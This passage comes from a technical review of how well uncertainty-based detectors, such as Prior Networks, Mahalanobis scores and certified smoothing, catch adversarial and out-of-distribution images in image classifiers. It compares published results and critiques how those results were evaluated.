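The rates above 90% arose because the iterative attacks made the networks more certain than they were on benign images, as in Hein and colleagues' PGD test. Malinin and Gales suggested rejecting inputs whose scores are too far above or below a typical value, but did not evaluate this rule. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested reversed scores, which treat low uncertainty as suspicious, on PGD images. It warned that these scores provide no real defence because they depend on knowing in advance that the attack has made the network overconfident.

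Black-box attacks, crafted on a network of the same kind with different starting weights, had low joint success rates against all four systems. The adversarially trained Prior Network resisted them best and the basic one worst.

### Attacks that target the detector

Malinin and Gales's adaptive attack swaps the two most likely classes to keep the uncertainty unchanged. If the network gives a picture 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and 2% for "ship", the attacker searches for a change to the picture that produces 8%, 90% and 2%, which has the same entropy. For a Prior Network, the attacker can swap the concentrations instead, which would also preserve the precision and every measure based on it.

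In a 2018 experiment, this attack used MIM for up to 100 steps, with changes limited to 40 brightness levels. It made the ordinary network predict the intended wrong label almost every time, with entropies that perfectly matched those for benign images. Dropout resisted somewhat better, but its mutual information also became almost indistinguishable from that of benign images. The attack made the basic Prior Network predict the intended label only 45% of the time, and the adversarially trained one 40%. The AUROCs of both Prior Networks fell by only about ten points.

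Malinin and Gales took this as support for the manifold argument and wrote that, with appropriate measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks are not a great security concern. Their later results weaken both conclusions. Their 2018 attack on Prior Networks swapped the concentrations. In 2019, they compared it with a simpler attack that swaps only the probabilities and ignores the precision, and found that the simpler attack changed the label and evaded detection more often. They suggested that two sharp Dirichlets at different corners overlap so little that the optimisation struggles to move between them. The 40% and 45% may therefore reflect a poor search more than a lack of adversarial images.

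The 2019 tests used the stronger attack, with a limit of 30 levels and up to 1,000 steps. They also added the missing baseline, which was an ordinary network with adversarial training, and a dropout version of that network. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate reached its maximum of 0.5 against all the baselines, compared with 0.25 against the Prior Network. On CIFAR-100, the Prior Network's advantage was smaller, though the attack still needed considerably more steps against it than against the baselines.

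The targets may explain part of this difference. With ten classes, the adversarial target has about ten times the mutual information of the benign one. With 100 classes and the same values of β, it has only about twice as much (0.41 versus 0.21), so an attacker has a much smaller gap to close.

A joint success rate of 0.25 is clearly better than 0.5, but it is still poor for a working system, which would reject a quarter of its benign images and let a quarter of the attacks through. A conference reviewer read the plots as showing that the attack eventually changed the Prior Network's predicted class more than 90% of the time, and that dropout did better only on this measure. The Prior Network's advantage therefore came mostly from detecting attacks.

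Adaptive attacks crafted on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely against the Prior Networks on both datasets. But the same attacks had also failed against the ordinary and dropout networks in 2018, so this result doesn't show a special benefit of Prior Networks. An attack tuned closely to one network's uncertainty may transfer badly to another.

### Limits of these tests

Malinin and Gales said their evaluation was limited to strong L-infinity attacks. An L2 version of their own attack was slightly more successful. They left two other strong attacks for future work: C&W, which keeps the L2 norm of the change small, and EAD, which does the same for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Adapting either to a Prior Network is not straightforward. They trained with single-step FGSM because iterative attacks would have made training much slower.

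The reviewer doubted that the extra steps an attacker needs are evidence of robustness. A defence can also slow an attack by masking the model's gradients, which makes them less useful for finding adversarial images even though those images are just as close to the originals. The attacker then needs more steps or a better method. The reviewer accepted that the Prior Network was significantly better on the joint success rate, but still found the evidence unconvincing. The reviewer also asked for results at thresholds that accept 80%, 95% and 99% of benign images. All three are more lenient than the threshold used for the reported joint success rate of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, so the rate at each would be at least that high.

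The reviewer also objected to the limit of 30 levels, because the standard for CIFAR-10 is 8, which Salvatore and colleagues still describe as the most common choice. A larger limit gives the attacker more freedom, but it can also make detection easier, because an iterative attack tends to use most of its allowance and a heavily altered image is easier to tell from a benign one. In training, Malinin and Gales also moved the targets for the most slightly altered images towards those of benign images. Results at 30 levels therefore don't show how well the method would work at 8, and the reviewer regretted that Malinin and Gales had not rerun the experiments at that setting. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper for the idea of reverse KL, but noted that the empirical evaluation needed improvement.

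## Does detection hold against an attacker who knows the detector?

Malinin and Gales designed both the Prior Networks and the attacks on them, so tests by other researchers are stronger evidence. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and found that adversarial images were much harder to detect than researchers had believed, in many cases even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Later studies attacked Dirichlet models too, and a theorem now gives a general reason to doubt very strong detection results.

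### Attacks on the predicted label

Kopetzki and colleagues attacked four Dirichlet models: a Prior Network, a Posterior Network, an evidential network and a distilled ensemble. They used two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two tabular datasets. Three members of the team had also designed the Posterior Network, so the test was not fully independent. The attacker always knew the network's weights and tried to change either only the predicted class (a label attack) or only the uncertainty score (an uncertainty attack).

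Each attack could change an image by at most a set L2 distance, or radius, and the radii ranged from 0.1 to 4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A change of radius 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 256, and a change of radius 4 moves each by about 18.

The table shows the results of label attacks on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 version of the paper. The detection score is differential entropy.

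| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Prior Network | 77.8 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy, other three models | 71.7–73.9 | 11.5–20.5 | 1.5–2.7 | 0.0–0.4 |
| Detection AUPR, Prior Network | 53.3 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Detection AUPR, Posterior Network | 63.4 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Detection AUPR, distilled ensemble | 55.8 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
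| Detection AUPR, evidential network | 48.4 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

Chance level is 50 in this test, because attacked and unattacked images were equally numerous. The lowest possible AUPR is not 0, however. Suppose a detector ranks every attacked image behind every unattacked one. When it reaches the first attacked image, its precision is close to zero. By the last one it has rejected everything, half of which is attacked, so its precision has risen to 50%. In a large test where positives make up a share π of the inputs, the average over all positives is

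$$\mathrm{AUPR}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln(1-\pi)$$

If the two groups are the same size, a full reversal, where every attacked image looks more certain than every unattacked one, gives a score of 1 − ln 2, or 30.7 on the table's scale. The Posterior Network scored 31.2 and the distilled ensemble 31.4, so nearly every attacked image looked more certain than the unattacked ones. The Prior Network's 35.4 is about three quarters of the way from chance to a full reversal.

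The attacker achieved this without trying to influence the uncertainty. As in earlier tests with PGD, pushing an image firmly into a wrong class also tended to make the network more certain.

The network's certainty also stopped indicating which predictions were correct, and at radius 0.5 the Prior Network was usually more certain about its mistakes than about its correct answers. It classified 54% of the attacked images correctly at that radius. Using the precision of the network's Dirichlet to pick out the correct predictions gave an AUPR of 37.6, compared with 54 for a random score and about 34 for the worst possible score.

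Two results are more favourable. On MNIST, the Prior Network had a detection AUPR of 97.1 at radius 0.5, but this is weak evidence by itself because the network still classified 97.4% of those digits correctly, leaving few successful attacks to detect. At radius 4, where its accuracy was only 4.8%, the AUPR was still 82.9. On CIFAR-10, replacing differential entropy with mutual information raised the Posterior Network's AUPR at radius 4 from 31.2 to 80.7. An attacker who knew about the detector would have targeted whichever measure it used, so this improvement is not yet evidence of a working defence.

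The CIFAR-10 Prior Network was trained with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers and no adversarial images. It corresponds to Malinin and Gales's basic version, which they had also found vulnerable, not to the version they trained to flag attacks. It kept far more accuracy under attack than the other models without any adversarial training. All the attacks used the network's gradients, so gradient masking could explain part of that advantage.

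### Attacks on the uncertainty score

An uncertainty attack can make a benign photograph look unfamiliar, so that the system rejects an input it should handle, or make a house number look familiar, so that the system accepts it. The next table shows the results when the attacker altered only the benign photographs.

| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
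|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, AUPR | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Prior Network, AUROC | 62.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Posterior Network, AUROC | 87.0 | 71.9 | 30.2 | 20.2 | 9.7 |
| Distilled ensemble, AUROC | 87.0 | 76.0 | 29.3 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Evidential network, AUROC | 88.0 | 69.1 | 24.6 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

The attack reversed the Prior Network's ranking almost completely, as the AUROC of 0.3 confirms. The positives are the CIFAR-10 images, which make up only 28% of the inputs, so chance-level AUPR is 27.8 and the formula gives a floor of 15.4. Assuming a chance level of 50 would make the change in AUPR look like a fall from slightly useful to bad.

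Attacks at radius 0.5 were enough to push all four models well below chance. Attacks on the house numbers had similar effects. At radius 4, they reduced the AUROC to 1.6 for the Prior Network, 0.1 for the distilled ensemble, 19.4 for the Posterior Network and 24.0 for the evidential network.

Neither type of attacker had to obtain both a wrong label and a normal-looking score, whereas Malinin and Gales's adaptive attack tried to do both at once. This difference doesn't matter for an OOD image, which has no correct label among the known classes, so the attacker only needs to make it look familiar.

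Detection held up better on MNIST. The Prior Network still separated attacked digits from Japanese characters with an AUROC of 97.1 at radius 1, but this fell to 8.7 at radius 4. On the motor measurements, the smallest attack, a change of radius 0.1 (about 1.4% of the range of each of the 49 features), cut the evidential network's AUROC from 74.2 to 21.4 and the Posterior Network's from 85.3 to 49.1.

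Some models seemed to recover on this dataset as the attacks grew larger. When the attacker altered the OOD measurements, the Posterior Network's AUROC fell to 27.3 at radius 0.5 but rose to 99.5 at radius 4. This rise must reflect a failed search by the attacker, because every change allowed at radius 0.5 is also allowed at radius 4, and a competent attacker can't do worse with the larger limit. The 99.5 therefore doesn't measure how secure the network is, although Kopetzki and colleagues suggested that the network's density estimates might explain its good scores under large attacks.

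### Certificates against every small change

An attack that fails does not rule out a better one. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's skill. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. For a question with two possible answers, noise of standard deviation σ and a majority share of p, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every L2 change smaller than

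$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a majority of 84% gives a radius of about 0.5 and a majority of 97.7% gives a radius of about 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that the L2 guarantee for Gaussian noise is tight, and used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

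Kopetzki and colleagues applied smoothing to the detector that classifies inputs as benign or OOD. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on validation data. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images for which the smoothed detector's answer was both correct and certified at σ = 0.5.

| | Benign, ordinary training | OOD, ordinary training | Benign, noise in training | OOD, noise in training |
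|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 100.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 38.7 |
| Posterior Network | 0.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| Distilled ensemble | 53.0 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 45.1 |
| Evidential network | 13.1 | 94.3 | 63.9 | 85.6 |

The smoothed Prior Network labeled every image benign, so it was certifiably correct on all benign images and on no OOD images. The Posterior Network did the opposite and labeled every image OOD. Its wrong answers on benign images were all certified, with an average radius of 1.30, which Kopetzki and colleagues considered worse than an adversarial image. The noise used for smoothing was strong enough to obscure most of a photograph, so both networks were probably reacting to the noise rather than the content.

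Adding noisy images to the training data made the results more balanced, especially for the Posterior and evidential networks, but adding attacked images did not. A Prior Network trained on uncertainty attacks classified nearly everything as OOD at some noise levels and everything as benign at others. No combination of model and training that Kopetzki and colleagues tried performed equally well on both kinds of data.

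In the final 2021 version of their paper, Kopetzki and colleagues reported that adversarial training had only a minor effect but median smoothing made the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing takes the median uncertainty score over many noisy copies of an input. Unlike a majority vote, it doesn't require turning each score into a yes-or-no answer first.

Certificates can also cover the label and the uncertainty together. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) derives two radii for a classifier that rejects uncertain inputs. Within the first, the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low, which protects against attacks meant to cause needless rejections. Within the second, the classifier either keeps its label or becomes uncertain, so no attack can produce a confident wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the second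 radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius for a classifier that could not reject inputs.

### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never needs to reject an input. This link between the two tasks may help explain why the gain is only a fifth, even though rejecting an altered image sounds much easier than working out what it originally showed.

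In this theorem, a detector is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The classifier receives an altered image x̂ that is within ε/2 of x, and works as follows:

- If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label.
- If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

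The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The detector is robust over that distance, so its label for an accepted image must be correct. The argument works for any distance metric. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects every input that has an image within ε/2 to which the classifier gives a different label. It also rejects benign images close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images may be no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

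The main caveat is that nobody can use the construction as a practical classifier, because searching every image within a given distance of x̂ is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that even such a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because no one knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust. The limiting factor seems to be data, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and it does all its extra computation after training.

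The theorem covers only altered versions of benign images. It does not limit detection of unaltered OOD images, which have no correct label to recover, and it does not cover adversarial patches, whose usual measure of size is not a proper distance.

### Using the theorem to check published claims

Researchers have studied robust classifiers for longer and under stricter tests than detectors, and the theorem lets them use results on classifiers to judge a detector. Suppose a paper claims that its detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. That implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 levels. The best such classifier available to Tramèr without extra training data had about 79%, so the paper's claim deserves as much suspicion as a claimed breakthrough in robust classification.

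Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr used a conservative estimate:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate} - \text{error on benign images}$$

Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Grosse and colleagues' MNIST results at an L-infinity limit of 0.5 implied a classifier with at least 98% accuracy at a limit of 0.25, where the best classifier reached 94%. Miller and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%.

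Most of the 14 papers used only fixed attacks, but testing against an adaptive attack did not guarantee a plausible result. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive attacker, and their results still implied 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for the best classifier. On MNIST, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed such large changes could replace a 3 with a real image of an 8, so if a detector appeared to resist, the attack was weak.

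The same arithmetic applies to Malinin and Gales's adversarially trained Prior Network. Its joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 at a limit of 30 levels, so it rejected 25% of benign images and missed 25% of attacks. If its error on benign images was about 8%, as for their other networks, its robust accuracy was at least 42%, which implies a classifier with 42% accuracy at 15 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% at 13 levels and would presumably have had somewhat less at 15. The Prior Network's result is therefore conceivable, but it would put a 2019 network trained with single-step attacks roughly level with the best adversarial training of 2021. A stronger attack would probably have succeeded more often.

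A detector can pass the check and still be vulnerable. The Odds Are Odd, one of the two that passed, tests how an image's logits react to random noise, and attackers who knew about the test later evaded it.

Certified results are a useful check on the theorem because weak attacks can't inflate them. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had 39% accuracy at a distance of 4 levels, and a certified detector had 37% at 8 levels. For a classifier at 8 levels and a detector at 16, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both comparisons, the option to reject about doubled the distance at nearly the same accuracy, closely matching the theorem's prediction. Tramèr considers the comparison less meaningful for certified defenses, because unlimited computation would clearly help with certification.

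### Null labels and extra classes

Aldahdooh and colleagues report that attackers can circumvent Grosse and colleagues' extra-class method and that it performed badly on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can see the weights can search for inputs that the model assigns to neither the correct class nor the extra class.

Some developers therefore assume that the weights stay secret. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) proposed BUZz, which creates "buffer zones" between the classes. Several networks each classify a differently transformed version of the image, and the system outputs a null label unless they all agree. An attacker then has to change the image enough to cross the buffer zone, because a smaller change makes the networks disagree and the system reject the image.

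The attacker had the entire training set and could submit unlimited queries, but saw only the resulting labels. At most 11% of attacks succeeded on either CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, but the defence lowered accuracy on benign images by 11 to 18 percentage points. Users lose that accuracy whether or not anybody attacks. For example, if an ordinary network is 93% accurate and the defence lowers accuracy by 17 points and stops 93% of attacks, the system handles about 71% of attacked images properly but gets only 76% of unattacked images right.

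*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) compared nine defences under the same conditions. Two of them, BUZz and The Odds Are Odd, can output a null label. The paper measured how many more adversarial images each defence handled correctly than an undefended network did. The seven defences without a null label each gained less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who had all the training data and could query the defence. Against the momentum iterative method, the largest version of BUZz gained 66.7 points and The Odds Are Odd gained 31.9.

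The null label may have helped. This kind of attacker trains a substitute network on the labels that the defence returns, and cannot use an image that comes back with a null label. However, the benefit did not always carry over to other data. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, The Odds Are Odd gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. BUZz worked on both but lost 17.1 and 15.8 points of benign accuracy. Some of BUZz's designers took part in the comparison, so it was not an independent test of BUZz.

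BUZz relies on disagreement between networks, and The Odds Are Odd relies on a statistical test. Neither trains an extra class, so their results don't show how Hosseini and colleagues' NULL label would perform. Hosseini and colleagues tested it against an attacker with at most 150 labelled images, whereas the attackers in the comparison of nine defences had up to 50,000 on CIFAR-10.

### A detector from 2026

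Despite this history, new detectors still appear without an adaptive test. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), for example, combines several ideas from this field. One network sorts images into six classes, one for unaltered images and five for different types of attack. A second stage makes ten slightly changed copies of the image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much a classifier's predictions and internal features vary across the copies. An evidential network then uses five such measurements to choose among the same six classes and estimate its uncertainty.

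On Tiny ImageNet, the complete system separated unaltered from attacked images with an AUROC of 92.1. Replacing the evidential output with a softmax reduced this to 85.8. The complete system's AUROC was 96.1 for FGSM and 94.2 for PGD. It was lower for types of attack absent from training. It was 86.5 for PGD combined with rotation and scaling, and about 84 to 86 for C&W, DeepFool and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The AUROC ranged from 88.2 to 91.2 for attacks made on other networks.

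Boughdiri and colleagues describe their attacker as a white-box adversary with complete access to the target model, but they report no attack aimed at the six-class network, the stability measurements or the evidential output. In the terms of Aldahdooh and colleagues, these attackers know the classifier but have zero knowledge of the detector. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

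It is also unclear how the evidential network could have learned to name five types of attack when, according to the paper, it trained only on unaltered images. The reported scores may well be accurate for the attacks tested, but most of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined had offered the same kind of evidence, and the attacks that later broke detectors were designed with the detector in mind.

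## Can out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs be told apart from each other?

A detector can reject both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs without distinguishing between them. Telling them apart is harder, and few researchers have tested it. Networks have learned to identify particular types of attack, and some detection scores differ between adversarial and out-of-distribution images, but these differences often depend on the attack or dataset used.

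The distinction matters because the two kinds of input call for different responses. If a wildlife camera keeps photographing an animal that its classifier doesn't know, someone should label the photographs and add a class. If an attacker is sending the classifier adversarial images, the operator should look for the sender. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which follows the same team's work on the confidence loss, describes a way to automate part of the first response. It adds a class to a trained network by averaging the features of the new examples, without retraining. If adversarial images slipped in among those examples, the system would learn a new class made partly of altered images from classes it already knew.

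### Why naming is harder than flagging

To flag an input, a detector only needs a score that is unusual for benign images. Suppose benign images score about 1, while out-of-distribution images of house numbers and adversarial images of ships both score about 5. A threshold of 3 catches both kinds, but no rule based on that score alone can separate them.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found this kind of overlap in several detectors for CIFAR-10 networks. The test images included butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped CIFAR-10 images and FGSM images. Each group scored differently from benign images, so the AUROCs were high, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily. Accuracy dropped markedly when the task was to name the group, even for a small network trained on labelled examples. The FGSM and flipped images scored closer to benign images than the butterflies and digits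 did. The scores reflected an image's distance from the benign data more than the kind of difference.

A detector could also compare an image with every class to tell the two kinds of input apart. According to *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), an adversarial image is probably typical of its true class and anomalous for the predicted class. An attacked ship labelled "cat" should look odd for a cat but normal for a ship, whereas an out-of-distribution image, such as a house number, should look odd for every class. However, the attack also changes the network's internal features, and in the later layers the attacked ship may no longer resemble a ship.

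Researchers disagree on whether adversarial images are OOD. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) describes them as altered benign images rather than samples from a completely different distribution. Kopetzki and colleagues assume that they lie outside the natural data distribution and that a good uncertainty estimate should therefore flag them. Both descriptions fit the attacked ship image, because its content is familiar but its pixel pattern is not.

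### What the training targets ask for

A Prior Network is trained to separate out-of-distribution inputs from adversarial ones only if the two have different training targets. In 2018, Malinin and Gales gave CIFAR-100 photographs (out-of-distribution) and FGSM images (adversarial) the same flat target. The loss is lowest when the network produces the same output for both, so any remaining difference is accidental.

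Their 2019 recipe gives adversarial images a target that slightly favours the correct class. For ten classes, the targets compare as follows:

| Image | Concentrations | Largest logit | Probability of leading class | Precision | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (101, 1, …, 1) | 4.62 | 0.92 | 110 | −33.3 |
| Adversarial | (2, 1, …, 1) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 11 | −13.2 |
| OOD | (1, 1, …, 1) | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | −12.8 |

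If a network matched its targets exactly, any of these scores could separate adversarial from OOD images, for example with a precision threshold of 10.5. But real outputs vary around their targets, and even small variation can hide the difference. Suppose each of the ten logits for an OOD image varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The largest logit then averages 0.69 and the precision averages about 11, matching the adversarial target. The same variation would hardly affect the separation from benign images, whose largest logit is 4.62.

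The loss also does little to make the network learn the difference. With reverse KL-divergence, a flat output has a loss of 254 on a benign image and 0.53 on an adversarial one. Malinin and Gales multiplied the adversarial part of the loss by 30, which raises the 0.53 to 16. They trained these networks without OOD photographs, so their experiments can't show whether one network could learn both targets.

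A developer could widen the gap between adversarial and OOD images by raising β for adversarial images from 1 to 10. The correct class would then have a probability of 0.55, and the mutual information would be 0.19, compared with 0.37 for OOD images and 0.035 for benign ones. But this would also move adversarial images closer to benign ones and make them harder to detect.

Using two extra classes, one for out-of-distribution inputs and one for adversarial inputs, avoids this trade-off. Splitting the probability evenly between them gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or 0.69, the same as splitting it evenly between "cat" and "dog". Training therefore pushes the network to tell an attacked ship from a house number as strongly as it pushes it to tell a cat from a dog. As with a single extra class, though, the result is weak evidence of how the network would handle an attack or an object unlike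 the training outliers.

A single extra class doesn't provide this incentive. Abbasi and colleagues plotted the features of a network whose extra class was trained only on CIFAR-100 photographs. Both those photographs and FGSM images were separate from the benign images, while some other adversarial images were grouped with their true classes. The extra class therefore couldn't indicate whether an image was adversarial or out-of-distribution.

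### One formula with separate tuning

Lee and colleagues' 2018 method is a well-known attempt to detect both kinds of input with one score. It measures how far an image's features f(x) are from the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the list of average feature values for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more if the feature varies little. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an image differs from the class average by 3 in each. The first feature adds 9 to the squared distance and the second adds only 0.09.

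The detector first changes the image slightly to raise its score, which tends to rise more for benign images than for abnormal ones. It then computes M at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the results. A logistic regression learns the layer weights from examples of benign and abnormal images.

This method produces a different detector depending on which abnormal examples are used to tune it. For each OOD test, Lee and colleagues tuned it with 1,000 benign images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they tested on. For each attack, they used a tenth of the test images and their attacked versions. They also tried tuning only on FGSM images, which requires no knowledge of the OOD data or the other attacks. The table shows AUROCs for a residual network.

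| Abnormal test images | CIFAR-10, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-10, tuned on FGSM | CIFAR-100, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-100, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.1 | 95.5 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| LSUN | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 82.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| C&W | 95.8 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 91.0 |

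With CIFAR-10 as the benign data, a detector tuned on FGSM images still worked well on most other types of input. With CIFAR-100, it still detected attacks well but was much worse at detecting unfamiliar photographs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of benign CIFAR-100 images, the share of house-number images it rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

Each of these AUROCs compares benign images with one abnormal group. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the detector could separate house numbers from attacked images, and the two groups could have identical scores even if both AUROCs were 99. The separate layer scores might be more useful than their sum for telling the groups apart. Early layers gave better results than the final features for LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool, so the most informative layer depends on the kind of input.

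The tuning can transfer badly. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, adapted the Mahalanobis detector to a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. When they tuned it on photographs of places, it detected other photographs of places with an AUROC of 99. When they tuned it on house numbers instead, its AUROC on places was 3, meaning it rated almost every place as more normal than the benign images. With VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the detector scored 99 either way.

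Adversarial images can also be a poor substitute for unfamiliar ones when training a detector. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (2022) describes a detector for a system trained to recognize only the digits 0 and 1. When trained with adversarially generated outliers, the detector easily separated those outliers from 0s and 1s but failed to detect real 2s and 3s. Training with real 8s and 9s as outliers worked better because they resembled the 2s and 3s more closely.

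### Naming the attack

If attacks leave recognisable traces, a system could detect an adversarial image by identifying the attack that produced it. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents a system called DeCLaW that does this. It records the values that enter one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compares their histogram with the usual histogram for unaltered images. Attacks change the histogram only slightly, so DeCLaW measures details such as the number of unusually low values. A second network uses 176 such measurements to assign the image to one of 12 classes, one for unaltered images and 11 for different attacks.

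DeCLaW recognised 93% of unaltered images and 96% of attacked ones. It almost never confused PGD with C&W. Its overall accuracy at identifying the attack was 93.5%, but Manohar-Alers and colleagues calculated this after merging the attacks it often confused, which removed many of the errors from the count.

Identifying the specific attack looks harder without this kind of merging. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022), a vision transformer given only the altered images correctly identified which of nine attacks had produced them in 45.1% of cases. Chance is 11%, so the attacks do leave different traces. This result isn't directly comparable to DeCLaW's, because the attacks were different and DeCLaW had access to the classifier's internal values.

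DeCLaW has no class for OOD inputs. It would have to label a photo of a house number as unaltered or as one of the attacks, and Manohar-Alers and colleagues did not report which label it would give. They also did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. They suggested a company could keep the system hidden, because it would run in the background and users would not need to see its output.

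### Tests with all three kinds of input

Capelli and colleagues applied one threshold to every kind of input, because a deployed system can't know which kind it will receive. The threshold accepted 95% of the benign CIFAR-100 images that the network classified correctly. They compared seven detectors, including their own, MACS. MACS examines which class the features at each layer suggest and measures how closely this pattern matches the usual pattern for the predicted class. Feature squeezing filters the image in several ways and checks how much the prediction changes. The table shows the percentage of images that four of the detectors wrongly accepted on VGG-16, so lower is better.

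| Input | Maximum softmax | MACS | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 57 | 46 | 47 | 75 |
| Places | 50 | 44 | 67 | 83 |
| PGD | 85 | 73 | 32 | 85 |
| C&W | 30 | 50 | 16 | 95 |
| DeepFool | 19 | 36 | 67 | 84 |
| Strongest corruptions | 68 | 54 | 70 | 67 |

No detector did well on every kind of input. The Mahalanobis detector was tuned on the network's correct and incorrect predictions for benign images, and it missed most inputs of every other kind. The maximum softmax probability caught most DeepFool images but few PGD images. Capelli and colleagues explain that, with the settings they used, DeepFool and C&W stop when the wrong class is only slightly ahead, while PGD continues until the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label.

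Kalita and Singh (2026) used this overconfidence differently in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They made six mild changes to each image, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it, and computed a consistency score from how often the predicted label stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. They tested this score on 14 CIFAR-10 networks and compared it with other scores. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels.

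| AUROC against benign images | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 8 levels | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.0 | 2.3 | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Consistency | 82.9 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 80.1 |

Consistency was low for both attacked and unfamiliar images, so it could flag either kind but not distinguish between them. Confidence was unusually high for the stronger PGD images and unusually low for the unfamiliar ones, so a system could use consistency to flag an image and confidence to guess why it was abnormal. Kalita and Singh did not test this combination, but their results suggest it would separate strong PGD images from house numbers quite well.

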